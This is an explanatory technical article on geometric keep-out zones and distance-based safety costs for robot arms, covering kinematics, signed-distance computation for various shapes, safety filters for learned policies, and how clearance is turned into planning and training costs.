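# Geometric keep-out zones and distance-based safety costs for robot arms

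## What is a keep-out zone for a robot arm?

A keep-out zone is a region of space that some or all of a robot arm must not enter. Engineers define these zones around people, machines and fragile goods. Software compares the arm's position with the zones and slows, stops or redirects the arm when it comes too close. Makers of factory robots offer keep-out zones as a setting in their controllers. More recently, researchers have applied the same geometry to arms controlled by neural networks.

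Suppose a robot arm has to carry a cup across a table, past a person's hand and an open laptop. The simplest protection is a keep-out zone around each, for example a sphere of 20 cm radius around the hand and a box that extends 5 cm beyond the laptop on every side. The sphere has to move with the hand, while the box can stay where it is. If the cup is full, the box may also need a column above it, because a spill can ruin the laptop without any contact. The column would keep out the cup but let the arm's elbow through.

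The cup counts as part of the arm while the gripper holds it. Clearance is the smallest distance between the arm, including the cup, and a hazard. It is negative when they overlap. The extra 5 cm around the laptop is a margin, meaning clearance beyond what is needed to avoid contact.

### From joint angles to positions

An arm is a chain of rigid links connected by joints. Its motors turn the joints, but the hand and the laptop have positions in the room, so checking the arm against a zone requires converting joint angles into positions. *Chapter 5. Robot Kinematics*, a University of Illinois teaching text, defines the configuration as the list of joint coordinates, usually angles, and forward kinematics as the calculation of every link's position from the configuration. It defines the workspace as the two- or three-dimensional world in which the robot operates, though roboticists also use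 the word more narrowly, for the places a gripper can reach.

For an arm with two joints that moves in a plane, the calculation fits in a few lines. Put the shoulder at the origin, let the links have lengths L₁ and L₂, and let q₁ be the shoulder angle and q₂ the angle by which the elbow bends away from the line of the first link. Then:

elbow: x = L₁ cos q₁, y = L₁ sin q₁

gripper: x = L₁ cos q₁ + L₂ cos(q₁ + q₂), y = L₁ sin q₁ + L₂ sin(q₁ + q₂)

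In the next example, both links are 0.5 m long, and the keep-out zone is a circle of radius 0.15 m around the point (0, 0.6). The gripper can reach its target, (0.5, 0.5), in two ways. With q₁ = 0° and q₂ = 90°, the elbow is at (0.5, 0) and the whole arm stays at least 0.36 m from the edge of the zone. With q₁ = 90° and q₂ = −90°, the gripper is at the same point, still 0.36 m clear, but the elbow is at (0, 0.5), which is 5 cm inside the zone. A check of the gripper's position alone cannot distinguish the two configurations.

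Speeds need a second tool, the Jacobian: the matrix that converts joint velocities into the velocity of a chosen point on the arm. Fakhari (2024), in *An Introductory Example*, derives it for the two-joint arm. Written out, with ω₁ and ω₂ for the speeds at which the two joints turn, the gripper's velocity is:

ẋ = −(L₁ sin q₁ + L₂ sin(q₁ + q₂)) ω₁ − L₂ sin(q₁ + q₂) ω₂

ẏ = (L₁ cos q₁ + L₂ cos(q₁ + q₂)) ω₁ + L₂ cos(q₁ + q₂) ω₂

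The four coefficients, arranged in two rows of two, are the gripper's Jacobian. Bending the elbow joint does not move the elbow itself, so the elbow has a different Jacobian, given by ẋ = −L₁ sin q₁ ω₁ and ẏ = L₁ cos q₁ ω₁. In the second configuration above, if only the shoulder turns, at 0.2 radians per second, the gripper moves 0.1 m/s to the left and 0.1 m/s forward, while the elbow moves 0.1 m/s to the left. Software that pushes an arm away from a region therefore needs the Jacobian of whichever point is at risk, and that point can change from one moment to the next.

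### One region, four uses

The regions around the hand and the laptop can be used as a hard stop, a constraint on a planner, a cost in training, or the basis of a run-time filter. These uses provide different protection even though the geometry is the same.

A hard stop is the crudest of these. FANUC's *Dual Check Safety (DCS)* describes a function that continuously monitors the position of the tool and arm and halts the robot immediately when it leaves the area its user has set. This makes the person safer but ends the task, leaving the cup in mid-air until somebody intervenes. Because the arm begins to stop only after it crosses the boundary, whoever draws the zone has to add the arm's stopping distance.

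A motion planner uses the zone before the arm moves. It searches for a path from start to goal that keeps every part of the arm outside the zone, so the cup goes around the hand. The path is valid only for the scene used in planning. If the person reaches for the laptop halfway through, the planner has to search again.

Training costs come in when nobody computes a path at all, because a policy, a function from what the robot observes to what it does next, produces the motion step by step. In reinforcement learning the policy improves by trial and error, and a reward scores its progress on the task. A cost is a second number, separate from that reward, for how unsafe a state or action is; the simplest geometric cost is 1 whenever the arm is inside a zone and 0 otherwise. Constrained reinforcement learning then looks for the policy π that solves:

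maximise E( Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) ) subject to E( Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ) ) ≤ d

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and the action at time step t, r is the reward, c is the cost, the sums run over one attempt at the task, and E is the average over the attempts that π produces. Many versions also give later steps less weight. The designer chooses the budget d. Because the constraint applies only to the average, a single attempt can go far over the budget. With d = 1, a policy meets the budget exactly if it never enters the zone in 99 attempts and spends 100 time steps inside it in the hundredth. Such a policy may be tolerable when the zone surrounds a laptop, but it is hard to accept when the zone surrounds a person's hand.

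The policies that control robot arms are increasingly vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot motions. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) writes such a policy as a probability distribution over actions, π(aₜ | o≤ₜ, l), where o≤ₜ is everything the robot has observed so far (images, and in some systems its own joint positions) and l is the instruction, such as "pick up the red block and place it in the bowl". Most of these policies learn by imitation. Training raises the probability of the actions that human experts took in recorded demonstrations, and the objective contains no term for clearance. Any distance the policy keeps from laptops comes from the demonstrators' habits. One remedy is to add a constrained stage to the training, and *WBAG* (Zhen, Jo and colleagues,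 2026) cites the 2025 method SafeVLA as an example.

Zhen and colleagues instead leave the trained policy unchanged and add a safety filter, a program that checks each commanded motion and changes it if it would break a safety condition. At every step, the filter searches for the permitted command closest to the one the policy issued. The safety condition comes from a control barrier function, which limits how fast the clearance may shrink.

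The elbow problem is more acute with a VLA policy. The policy that Zhen and colleagues used outputs seven numbers per step: three for the gripper's translation, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it. None of them describes the elbow, because a separate controller works out the joint motions. *WBAG* compares guarding the gripper alone with guarding the whole arm in simulated tabletop tasks. When the filter protected only the gripper and the object it held, 68.40% of episodes ended without the robot displacing anything it had no reason to touch. When the filter also protected the rest of the arm, the figure was 97.38%. (The gripper-only results for the four groups of tasks average 66.9% rather than 68.40%, a small discrepancy next to the gap of about 30 points.) *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) presents a filter that guards a single ellipsoid around the gripper, and lists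 occasional upper-arm and elbow collisions among the filter's limitations.

### From potential fields to factory zones

None of this began with neural networks. Khatib (1986), in *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots*, observed that earlier work had treated collision avoidance as a planning problem, and that the planning level generally ran several orders of magnitude slower than a robot could respond. He proposed to handle avoidance in the fast, low-level controller instead. The arm moves as if through a field of forces in which the goal attracts the gripper and obstacles repel every part of the arm. His repulsive potential depends on the shortest distance ρ to the obstacle:

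U = ½ η (1/ρ − 1/ρ₀)² when ρ ≤ ρ₀, and U = 0 beyond that

The constant η sets the strength of the potential, and ρ₀ is the distance at which the obstacle begins to affect the arm. Khatib based the choice of ρ₀ on the arm's speed and braking ability. With ρ₀ = 20 cm, the potential increases ninefold as the arm moves from 10 cm to 5 cm from the obstacle, and it becomes infinite at the surface.

Khatib applied the repulsion to the closest point on each link, not just to the gripper. He used that point's Jacobian to turn the repulsive force into joint forces, and suggested treating the last link as longer to account for a tool or a load. A PUMA 560 arm used this method and a camera to avoid moving obstacles, with computers updating its motor commands 225 times per second. Khatib acknowledged that in a cluttered space the forces can cancel out before the arm reaches the goal, leaving it stuck.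 For example, if the cup's destination lies directly behind the person's hand, the arm may stop in front of the hand. To address this, he proposed having a slower planner supply intermediate goals.

Industrial controllers went for something cruder, and easier to verify. Brooks Automation, which makes the PreciseFlex arms, lets users define up to ten zones per robot, of the following types:

| Zone type | What counts as a violation | Permitted shapes | Safety status |
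|---|---|---|---|
| Keep out | The tool point enters the volume | Box, cylinder or sphere, at any angle | Uncertified |
| Stay within | The tool point leaves the volume | Box, cylinder or sphere, at any angle | Uncertified |
| Speed restrict, downward | The tool point descends too fast inside the volume (default limit 200 mm/s) | Unrotated box | "Certified", with certification in progress |
| Speed restrict, horizontal | The tool point moves sideways too fast inside the volume (default limit 200 mm/s) | Unrotated box | "Certified", with certification in progress |

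A violation cuts motor power. The last column shows that keep-out zones have the weakest safety standing. Brooks states that its keep-out and stay-within zones do not meet Category 3, a safety standard that requires fail-safe redundant logic. The speed zones do have that redundancy but are limited to simpler shapes, and the undated page that labels them "certified" also describes their certification as still under way. The downward limit is meant to keep a fast descent from trapping a hand against the table, the only motion that Brooks regards as intrinsically unsafe on several PreciseFlex models. For the hand in the cup scene, Brooks therefore offers a redundant limit on the tool's downward speed and a keep-out sphere that nobody should treat as a safety device. Brooks Automation's 2024 manual, *PreciseFlex Direct Drive Robots*, includes the warning "Software is not safety rated."

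Other manufacturers have certified the position check itself. FANUC's *Safety functions for robots* lists its joint and Cartesian position checks as Category 3. The lack of a certified position check at Brooks therefore reflects how that company built its zones, not a limit of keep-out zones in general.

The parts of the arm that are checked also vary. Brooks tests only the tool centre point, a point at the working end of the tool, and would pass both configurations of the two-joint arm above. Universal Robots' *Safety Planes* describes flat boundaries that apply to spheres around the tool and to the elbow, though a setting can exempt the elbow. It warns that other parts of the arm may cross these boundaries. A plane can also trigger a reduced mode instead of acting as a strict limit. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, advises that, depending on the hazard,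 individual axes need monitoring as well as the tool.

### Before contact and after it

A safety cost can also depend on events instead of distance. A simulator can detect when the arm touches something or an object moves, and training can penalize those events. The main difference from a geometric cost is timing. A geometric cost can rise while the arm is still 10 cm from the hand, early enough for a policy or a filter to respond. A contact cost stays at zero until the arm touches something, so it scores a miss by a millimetre the same as a miss by half a metre.

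SafeLIBERO, the simulated benchmark on which Zhen and colleagues tested their filter, counts an episode as unsafe only after a monitored object has moved more than 0.01 m from where it first settled. If the arm leans on the laptop without moving it, that contact does not count as a violation.

Measuring displacement afterwards is useful for scoring because it can detect failures that a geometric cost misses. A geometric cost depends on someone drawing the zone in the right place and on cameras locating the object correctly. If nobody marked the laptop, the geometric cost is zero even when the arm sweeps it off the table. A displacement test detects the fall as long as the laptop is among the objects it monitors. *WBAG* uses distances inside the filter and displacement in the scoring, so an error in the reconstructed geometry can still show up in the results.

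Geometric costs also err in the opposite direction by penalizing close passes that would have harmed nothing. Some tasks even require contact, since a gripper has to touch a cup before it can carry it. Zhen and colleagues therefore removed the target, its destination and any supporting surface from the list of obstacles. They used the simulator to identify those objects, but a robot in a real kitchen would have to identify them itself.

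## How is the distance from an arm to a forbidden region computed?

Hard stops, planners, training costs and safety filters all depend on clearance, the distance between the arm and a hazard. Software computes it by replacing the arm and each hazard with simpler shapes and measuring the distance between those shapes. A box takes only a few arithmetic operations to check, but it can block a lot of free space. Tighter shapes leave the arm more room, but they make queries slower or errors harder to bound.

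### Signed distance

The dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) defines the signed distance from a point p to a closed region A as:

s(p) = dist(p, A) − dist(p, everything outside A)

The first term is zero inside the region and the second is zero outside it, so the result is positive outside, zero on the surface and negative inside. Without the second term, every point inside the region would have the value zero, which would not indicate how deep the point is or which direction leads out.

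Moving the point by 1 cm changes the signed distance by at most 1 cm. The gradient of the signed distance, the vector of its slopes along x, y and z, has length 1 almost everywhere and points in the direction that increases the distance fastest. A controller can use that direction to push the arm away. The gradient does not exist at points equally close to separate parts of the surface, because the direction changes abruptly there.

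### Boxes, spheres and capsules

An axis-aligned box has faces parallel to the coordinate axes, so software stores only its centre and three half-extents, the distances from the centre to the faces. Let b be the half-extents and p a point measured from the centre. The query first finds how far the point lies beyond the faces in each direction, then combines the three numbers:

u = |p| − b, component by component

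s(p) = ‖max(u, 0)‖ + min( max(u₁, u₂, u₃), 0 )

For a box with half-extents of (0.20, 0.10, 0.15) m and a point at (0.30, 0.20, 0.05) m, u = (0.10, 0.10, −0.10). Setting the negative component to zero gives a distance of √(0.10² + 0.10²) = 0.141 m. If the point is the centre of a sphere of radius 0.06 m that covers part of a link, the sphere's clearance is 0.141 − 0.06 = 0.081 m.

For the point (0.15, 0.05, 0), u = (−0.05, −0.05, −0.15). All three components are negative, so the first term is zero and the second is −0.05 m, which means the point is 5 cm inside the box. The point is equally close to two faces, so a small step can switch the shortest way out between x and y, and the gradient jumps when this happens. Outside the box, the gradient turns gradually as the point moves around an edge.

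The main error of a box is the empty space it encloses. Suppose a round pole, 1 m long and 5 cm thick, leans at 45 degrees in a plane parallel to one pair of the box's faces. Its axis-aligned box measures about 0.742 × 0.742 × 0.05 m, or 0.0276 m³, which is about 14 times the pole's volume of 0.00196 m³. Aligning the box with the pole cuts the ratio to 1.3, but the software must then also store the box's orientation and rotate each query point into the box's frame.

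A capsule suits the pole better. It consists of all points within a radius r of a line segment, so software stores only the two endpoints and r. The distance from a point outside the capsule to its surface is the distance to the closest point on the segment, minus r. The capsule adds about 3% to the pole's volume, all of it in the rounded ends.

Spheres are simpler still because each has only a centre and a radius, but a long link needs many of them. If 20 spheres cover the pole, each must enclose 5 cm of its length. That takes a radius of 3.5 cm, so the spheres extend 1 cm beyond the pole's surface. Spheres with a radius of 2.5 cm would stay inside the pole but leave a third of its volume uncovered. The distance between two spheres has a smooth gradient as long as they do not share a centre. With two parallel capsules, however, a slight tilt can move the closest pair of points from one end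 to the other, which changes the direction in which to rotate the arm.

### Ellipsoids and superquadrics

An ellipsoid is a sphere stretched by different amounts along three axes. Software stores its centre, its orientation and its semi-axes a, b and c. Some filters for learned policies fit ellipsoids to camera data. A point is outside when this function is positive:

f(p) = (x/a)² + (y/b)² + (z/c)² − 1

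The sign of f reliably shows whether a point is inside or outside the ellipsoid, but its size does not measure distance. With semi-axes of 30, 5 and 5 cm, f is 0.78 at a point 10 cm beyond the tip and 8 at a point 10 cm from the side. A filter that keeps f above 0.78 would therefore keep the arm 10 cm from the tip but only 1.7 cm from the side. Computing the true distance takes a short iterative calculation, and the gradient of that distance is smooth outside the ellipsoid. Ellipsoids also fit corners badly, so the smallest one that encloses a box has 2.7 times the box's volume.

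Superquadrics fill in the corners with two more parameters, e₁ and e₂:

f(p) = ( |x/a₁|^(2/e₂) + |y/a₂|^(2/e₂) )^(e₂/e₁) + |z/a₃|^(2/e₁) − 1

A superquadric is an ellipsoid when both of its shape parameters equal 1, and it approaches a box as they approach 0. Other combinations give something close to a cylinder. Most earlier safety filters that used superquadrics took f itself as the control barrier function. In *SQ-CBF*, Zhao, Brunke and colleagues (2026) found that this can make the filter fail for numerical reasons, even when a safe command exists.

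The exponents make f grow very quickly with distance. With e₁ = e₂ = 0.2, f along the x axis is (x/a₁)¹⁰ − 1. If the half-width a₁ is 5 cm, f is 1,023 at a distance of 5 cm from the surface and over a million at 15 cm. The filter has to combine these values and their equally large gradients with ordinary joint speeds. When Zhao and colleagues evaluated the usual function on recordings of successful robot trials, its values ranged from about 10⁵ to 10¹⁷ and sometimes overflowed. The filter's optimization had no solution in 27.3% of instances in a handover task and 51.9% in a tabletop transport task. Processing each pair of shapes also took 57.42 ms, while the filter had to produce a new command every 10 ms.

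Zhao and colleagues instead use the true signed distance. They approximate each superquadric by a polyhedron with 200 × 200 surface points and apply the Gilbert–Johnson–Keerthi (GJK) algorithm, which repeatedly finds the points of two convex bodies that lie farthest in a chosen direction until it has located the closest pair. If the bodies overlap, a companion algorithm, EPA, measures the depth. Differentiating through GJK is difficult because the closest corner can change abruptly. Zhao and colleagues proved that the terms describing surface curvature cancel out, so the gradient needs only the closest pair and the direction between them. The proof requires strictly convex surfaces, which have no flat or straight parts, and this rules out the problem of the parallel capsules.

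A polyhedron with its corners on the surface lies slightly inside the true shape, so the computed distance can be too large. Zhao and colleagues allowed for this by adding a 0.84 mm margin to the 10 mm minimum. In two real tasks with ten trials each, a human operator steered the arm through the filter and completed every trial without a collision. A rival filter, which measured how far the shapes could grow before touching, succeeded in 40% of trials on one task and 90% on the other. However, the robot did not have to discover the obstacles' shapes, because the researchers matched camera data to complete models of known objects in still scenes and used motion capture in moving ones. The trials therefore support the distance calculation but do not show how well a superquadric would fit an unfamiliar object.

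### Meshes

A mesh stores the surface as triangles. A query finds the nearest triangle, usually after using bounding boxes to rule out distant groups of triangles. The distance is exact for the stored surface, but its sign is meaningful only if the surface is closed. GJK handles only convex shapes, so software that relies on it first splits a hollow object such as a mug into convex pieces. Inside a hollow, the gradient can jump when the nearest triangle changes from one wall to the other.

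Zhao and colleagues compared four models of the Franka FR3 arm on a grid of 5 mm cells. Coverage is the share of the arm's volume that lies inside the model. Excess is the empty space inside the model, as a percentage of the arm's volume.

| Model | Parts | Coverage | Excess | Strictly convex parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres | 21 | 59.08% | 2.57% | Yes |
| Cylinders and boxes | 15 | 99.00% | 45.23% | No |
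| Superquadrics | 15 | 97.14% | 28.69% | Yes |
| Manufacturer's collision model (meshes and boxes) | 17 | 97.28% | 1.92% | No |

With the sphere model, the arm collided in simulation while an operator lowered the gripper into a narrow basket. The collision was due more to the choice of those 21 spheres than to spheres in general, since larger ones would have covered more of the arm, though they would also have added more excess volume. Excess volume can slow operators down. They finished the basket task 26.8% faster on average with the superquadric filter than with the one built from cylinders and boxes. None of the four models covers the whole arm, so a clearance of zero in the model does not strictly rule out contact.

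### Voxel distance grids

Boxes and superquadrics suit objects that have already been separated from the scene, but a depth camera provides only points on the surfaces it can see. Mapping software merges these points into a grid of small cubes, or voxels. As *HERON* (2026) describes, the software records in each voxel the distance to the nearest obstacle surface. Looking up the distance at a given location then takes the same time however cluttered the scene is.

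Resolution limits the accuracy. A point inside a voxel lies at most 0.87 voxel widths from its centre, so reading the nearest stored value can be wrong by 4.3 cm with 5 cm voxels and by 0.9 cm with 1 cm voxels, in addition to any camera error. Interpolating between neighbouring voxels reduces the error and makes the distance continuous, though its gradient still jumps from cell to cell. (Poisson safety functions replace the stored distance with a smoother quantity.)

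The computed distance can also be out of date. In *From Perception to Assistance* (2026), an arm mounted on a four-legged robot uses 5 cm voxels and a distance grid that refreshes twice a second. Its control loop runs faster and reads the latest grid each time. A hand moving at 1 m/s travels 50 cm between refreshes, so such a grid is much more reliable for avoiding a shelf than for avoiding a moving person.

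Graphics processors have since made finer grids practical. *cuRoboV2* (Sundaralingam, Murali and Birchfield, 2026) merges depth images at millimetre resolution and computes distances throughout the workspace, whereas the earlier library nvblox computed them only in blocks near observed surfaces. At the scale of a robot arm's surroundings, Sundaralingam and colleagues report up to 10 times the speed of nvblox with an eighth of the memory. They also report detecting up to 99% of collisions.

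### From one point to the whole arm

All of these queries start from a point or a simple shape, and an arm has many. If spheres with centres xᵢ and radii rᵢ cover the links and the held object, the clearance at configuration q is:

c(q) = minᵢ ( s(xᵢ(q)) − rᵢ )

Forward kinematics gives each xᵢ(q). *Physics-Informed Eikonal Caging for Whole-Arm Manipulation Planning* (2026) reverses the roles by attaching a distance field to each link of the arm and taking the minimum over points sampled on the object. Gaps between samples make the computed distance too large, by up to 1.4 cm for a square grid with 2 cm spacing.

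To change the clearance, a controller has to know how it responds to each joint. The chain rule gives the answer as a product of the distance gradient and the Jacobian of the closest point:

∇c(q) = Jᵢ(q)ᵀ ∇s(xᵢ)

In the earlier example, the two-joint arm has 0.5 m links and the circular zone has radius 0.15 m around (0, 0.6). With q₁ = 60° and q₂ = −60°, the arm's closest point to the zone is the elbow, at (0.25, 0.43), with a clearance of 0.151 m. The distance gradient there is (0.83, −0.56), and rotating the shoulder at one radian per second moves the elbow at (−0.43, 0.25) m/s. The dot product of these vectors is −0.50, so the clearance shrinks at 0.50 m per radian of shoulder rotation. The second component of ∇c, for the elbow joint, is zero.

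Taking the minimum also creates kinks, even when each distance is smooth. Suppose the arm reaches around a post, with the forearm close to it on one side and the gripper close on the other. While the forearm is closest, following the gradient moves it away from the post, which brings the gripper closer. Once the gripper is closest, the gradient reverses, so a controller that follows it may make the arm shake.

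Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Regularized Deep Signed Distance Fields for Reactive Motion Generation*, measured how the method of computing distance affected the motion of a simulated two-armed robot. One controller computed distances to spheres around the robot's body and its other arm, and the direction of repulsion changed abruptly whenever the nearest sphere changed. That controller's jerkiness score, a sum of squared joint accelerations, was 812, compared with 12 for a controller that used a learned, smooth distance field.

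Zhao and colleagues avoid taking the minimum by giving each pair of shapes its own constraint in the filter. Another option is a soft minimum, −(1/k) ln Σ exp(−k dᵢ), which blends the distances dᵢ and has no kinks. With more than one distance, it is always lower than the true minimum. With 66 points and k = 100 per metre, it can be 4.2 cm lower, so the arm loses some usable space.

### A distance field for a moving person

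Software can move a mug's distance grid along with the mug, but a person changes shape with every movement, so a single fixed grid isn't enough. Liu and colleagues trained a neural network, ReDSDF, that takes the body's pose and a query point as inputs and returns the distance in one pass. The network stores weights instead of an explicit surface, and differentiating it gives the gradient.

The training data came from SMPL, a computer model that produces a realistic body surface from a pose, using 10,000 recorded human poses. Points on each surface were shifted outward by known distances, which served as their labels. A shifted point was discarded if it ended up closer to another part of the body, as happens between an arm and the torso, because its label would then overstate its distance from the body.

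The network's output blends two distances:

d(x, q) = (1 − σ) f(x, q) + σ ‖x − x_c‖

Here q is the person's pose, x_c is the centre of the body, for example the pelvis, and f is the learned distance to the skin. The weight σ rises smoothly from near 0 close to the body to near 1 far away, and the network also learns the range at which this happens. The blend prevents the wild values that neural networks can produce far from their training data, but at long range it overestimates the distance, which is unsafe. If the gripper is 2 m from the pelvis and the person stretches a hand 0.8 m towards it, the true distance is 1.2 m, while the formula tends towards 2 m. This error would hardly affect a controller that reacts only within a few tens of centimetres, but it would affect a speed limit that starts at 2 m.

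In 1,000 simulated sessions at a shared table, with a person whose recorded movements did not adjust to the robot, a cautious controller using the ReDSDF distance field collided 27 times, and one that tracked only the person's hands collided 86 times. The hand tracker used a simpler shape and also ignored the rest of the body, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either difference. Twenty-seven collisions in 1,000 sessions is also far too many for a protective device. Liu and colleagues judged the field's accuracy only by eye, so there is no measured error from which to set a safety margin.

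*VolumetricSMPL* (Mihajlovic, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a newer body model, uses a small network for each body part and takes the minimum of their outputs. When a point lies outside the padded boxes around all the parts, the model instead returns the distance to the nearest box. Because each box encloses its part, any error in this distance is an underestimate, which is the safe direction. The model runs about 10 times faster than COAP, a widely used predecessor that only separates inside from outside and so gives poor gradients away from the skin. Mihajlovic and colleagues tested it on reconstructing and animating people, not on robots.

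### The volume swept by a motion

The distances described so far are each measured at a single instant. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* points out that a constraint on such a distance ignores how fast the robot is moving and how quickly it can brake. Checking a planned motion at intervals can also miss a collision. An arm moving at 1 m/s travels 10 cm between checks 0.1 s apart, so a thin part of it could pass through a 5 cm pole between two checks.

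Reachability-based distance functions measure the distance to the entire volume that the arm sweeps during a motion. In Michaux, Chen and colleagues (2023), *Reachability-based Trajectory Design with Neural Implicit Safety Constraints*, every candidate motion accelerates steadily and then brakes to a stop, so a small set of numbers k describes it. The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the motion into short time intervals.
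2. For each link and interval, compute a shape that is certain to contain every position of the link during that interval. The shapes are polynomial zonotopes, which generalize boxes and carry the dependence on k along with them.
3. Enlarge each shape by the size of the obstacle, so that the obstacle shrinks to its centre point.
4. Wrap the shapes of each link in a convex hull, measure the distance from the obstacle's centre to each hull, and take the minimum over the links.

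Computing this distance for a seven-joint arm took 1.59 s per query, far too slow for control. Michaux and colleagues therefore trained a network on 5.12 million computed examples, and it returns a distance in about a millisecond.

Joho, Schwinn and Safronov (2024), at the industrial robot maker KUKA, trained a similar network that needs only the start and end configurations of a motion, in *Neural Implicit Swept Volume Models for Fast Collision Detection*. The following table compares the published errors and times, which come from different hardware and tests.

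| Method | Average error | Largest error | Query time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, GJK on superquadrics | Not given | 0.011 mm | 2.7 ms for about 800 pairs |
| Joho and colleagues, small network | 4.4 mm | Not given | 0.5 ms for 1,000 points |
| Joho and colleagues, large network | 3.1 mm | Not given | 2.2 ms for 1,000 points |
| Michaux and colleagues, swept volume | 5.5 mm | 11 cm | 0.75 ms |
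| Michaux and colleagues, separate instants 0.01 s apart | 8.0 mm | 17 cm | 1.12 ms |

The largest errors matter most for safety. In tests with the seven-joint arm, Michaux and colleagues added a buffer of 3 cm, about five times the average error but less than a third of the largest. They ran 500 trials for each combination of obstacle count and time limit, and none ended in a collision. This is good evidence of safety in similar scenes but not a guarantee, and they leave bounding the network's error to future work. They also compared their planner with an earlier one that computes the swept volume without a network. With five obstacles and 5 s per planning step, the earlier planner reached the goal in 487 of 500 trials, and the planner using the network did so in 401. With 0.033 s per step, the earlier planner never reached the goal, while the planner using the network reached it in 384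 trials. The survey *Toward Generalist Neural Motion Planners for Robotic Manipulators* (2026) lists a successor, CROWS, which covers the swept volume with spheres. "Conformalized" in its full name refers to a statistical method for bounding a model's error at a chosen confidence level.

Joho and colleagues use their network to pick promising motions, and a conventional geometric checker has to approve one before the robot moves. The checker is needed because the network, with a 5 mm margin, missed collisions in 0.6% of 10,000 test motions. Using the two together cut the average time to find a safe motion from 269 to 136 ms. The network's mistakes could slow the search but not cause a collision that the checker would have caught.

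### Distance in joint angles

A distance in metres does not directly measure how far the joints can turn. In the two-joint example, the elbow is 0.151 m from the zone, and the shoulder can turn another 0.32 radians before the elbow touches it. The optimizer has to work in joint angles, and forward kinematics makes the distance in metres a strongly nonlinear function of them. *Fast and Safe Trajectory Optimization for Mobile Manipulators* (2026) trains a network to return the distance in joint angles from the current configuration to the nearest one in contact. *CSSDF-Net* (2026) includes the arm's collisions with itself in the same distance.

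*Funnel planning and control for manipulators using neural Signed Configuration Distance Functions* (2026) uses the value as the radius of a ball of configurations around the queried one. If the network is accurate, every configuration in the ball is free of collisions, so a planner can accept the whole ball after one query. With several obstacles, the radius is the smallest of their values.

Radians are a poor unit for a keep-out rule because the same joint rotation moves different points on the arm by different distances. A turn of 0.1 radians at the shoulder moves a point 1 m from the shoulder by 10 cm and a point 0.5 m away by 5 cm. To keep the arm 20 cm from a hand, the software has to either enlarge its model of the hand by 20 cm before computing joint distances or measure the clearance in metres.

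## How is a distance turned into a cost?

To turn clearance into a cost, a designer must decide how much to penalize each distance and how to combine the penalties over a whole motion. Both decisions affect which of two motions looks safer, and one common way of combining penalties can give a motion that hits something a lower cost than one that touches nothing. In the formulas below, d is the clearance and m the margin, both in metres.

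### Indicators and hinges

The entry indicator is 1 when d < 0 and 0 otherwise, and computing it requires only a collision check, not a distance. However, it is constant on each side of the surface, so it gives a gradient-based optimizer no direction to move in.

Optimizers that try many random variations of a motion can work without a slope in the cost. *PISTO* (2026) presents such a planner and tests it with a fixed penalty for any detected collision. On more than 300 planning tasks for a Franka Panda arm, in scenes such as kitchens and bookshelves, 88.57% of its runs produced a path that avoided collisions and respected the joint limits. The figure was 63.05% for CHOMP, an older planner that follows the slope of a smooth distance cost. The two planners also differ in other ways, so the result shows that a fixed penalty can be good enough for planning, but not that it is better than a smooth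 cost.

A hinge uses the distance itself:

c = max(0, m − d)

The hinge is zero beyond the margin and, within it, rises by 0.01 for every centimetre the arm comes closer. It keeps rising at the same rate as the arm goes deeper into the obstacle, so reducing the cost still moves the arm towards the surface. The squared hinge rises slowly at the edge of the margin and faster towards the surface. Both versions stay finite at contact, whereas Khatib's potential becomes infinite.

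Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, tested how much this shape matters in training. A simulated arm learned to reach past two pillars that its policy could not observe, although they stood in nearly the same place every time. Every step reduced the reward by 0.05, and every step inside a pillar reduced it by a further 0.2. With only these penalties, the gripper learned to pass 9.6 mm from the pillars, on average over 30 training runs. Adding a squared hinge with an 80 mm margin increased the distance to 47.9 mm.

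Because the indicator is constant outside the pillars, the cost per step favours the shorter path. Multiplying the collision penalty by 25 left the clearance at 9.9 mm, and multiplying it by 50 raised the clearance only to 17.3 mm. Hao put these penalties into the reward instead of keeping a separate cost, and checked only the gripper's position against the pillars.

### CHOMP's obstacle cost

CHOMP starts from a rough guess at a path, often one that passes through obstacles, and improves it step by step. Ratliff, Zucker and Bagnell, in *CHOMP* (2009), define its objective as the sum of a smoothness term and an obstacle term. Because the first guess may collide, the obstacle term needs a useful slope inside obstacles as well as outside. At a single point on the arm, the cost is:

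c = m/2 − d when d < 0

c = (m − d)² / (2m) when 0 ≤ d ≤ m

c = 0 when d > m

With a 0.10 m margin, the cost is 0.0125 at a clearance of 5 cm, 0.05 at the surface and 0.06 at a depth of 1 cm. The three pieces join without a kink because the slope is zero at the edge of the margin and reaches its full steepness at the surface.

The planner then adds up this cost over the points of the arm's body and over the duration of the motion, multiplying it by the speed of each point:

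F = ∫ ∫ c( x(t, u) ) ‖ẋ(t, u)‖ du dt

Here x(t, u) is the position of body point u at time t, and ‖ẋ(t, u)‖ is its speed. Without the speed factor, the arm could reduce its cost by moving past an obstacle faster. If a point crosses a 20 cm stretch where c is 0.05, the crossing takes 0.4 s at 0.5 m/s and the cost is 0.020. At 1 m/s it takes 0.2 s and the cost is 0.010. Multiplying by the speed gives 0.010 in both cases, because the integral then runs over distance travelled instead of time. The optimizer can therefore lower the obstacle cost only by changing the path. Ratliff and colleagues show that the resulting gradient pushes each body point at right angles to its direction of motion.

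The speed factor makes the total cost of moving past a person's hand the same at any speed, and it makes the cost of standing still zero. The latter does little harm in a planner whose start and goal are fixed, but it would be a serious flaw in a training cost, because a policy could hold the gripper 1 mm from a hand for an hour without any penalty.

### Two paths, four scores

Two short motions pass the same object, each with five recorded clearances. Path A has clearances of 0.30, 0.20, −0.01, 0.20 and 0.30 m, so it hits the object once and otherwise stays well away. Path B stays 0.05 m from the object throughout. The margin is 0.10 m.

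| Score | Path A | Path B | Safer path by this score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator, summed | 1 | 0 | B |
| Hinge, summed | 0.11 | 0.25 | A |
| CHOMP cost, summed without speed | 0.060 | 0.0625 | A |
| Worst clearance | −0.01 m | 0.05 m | B |

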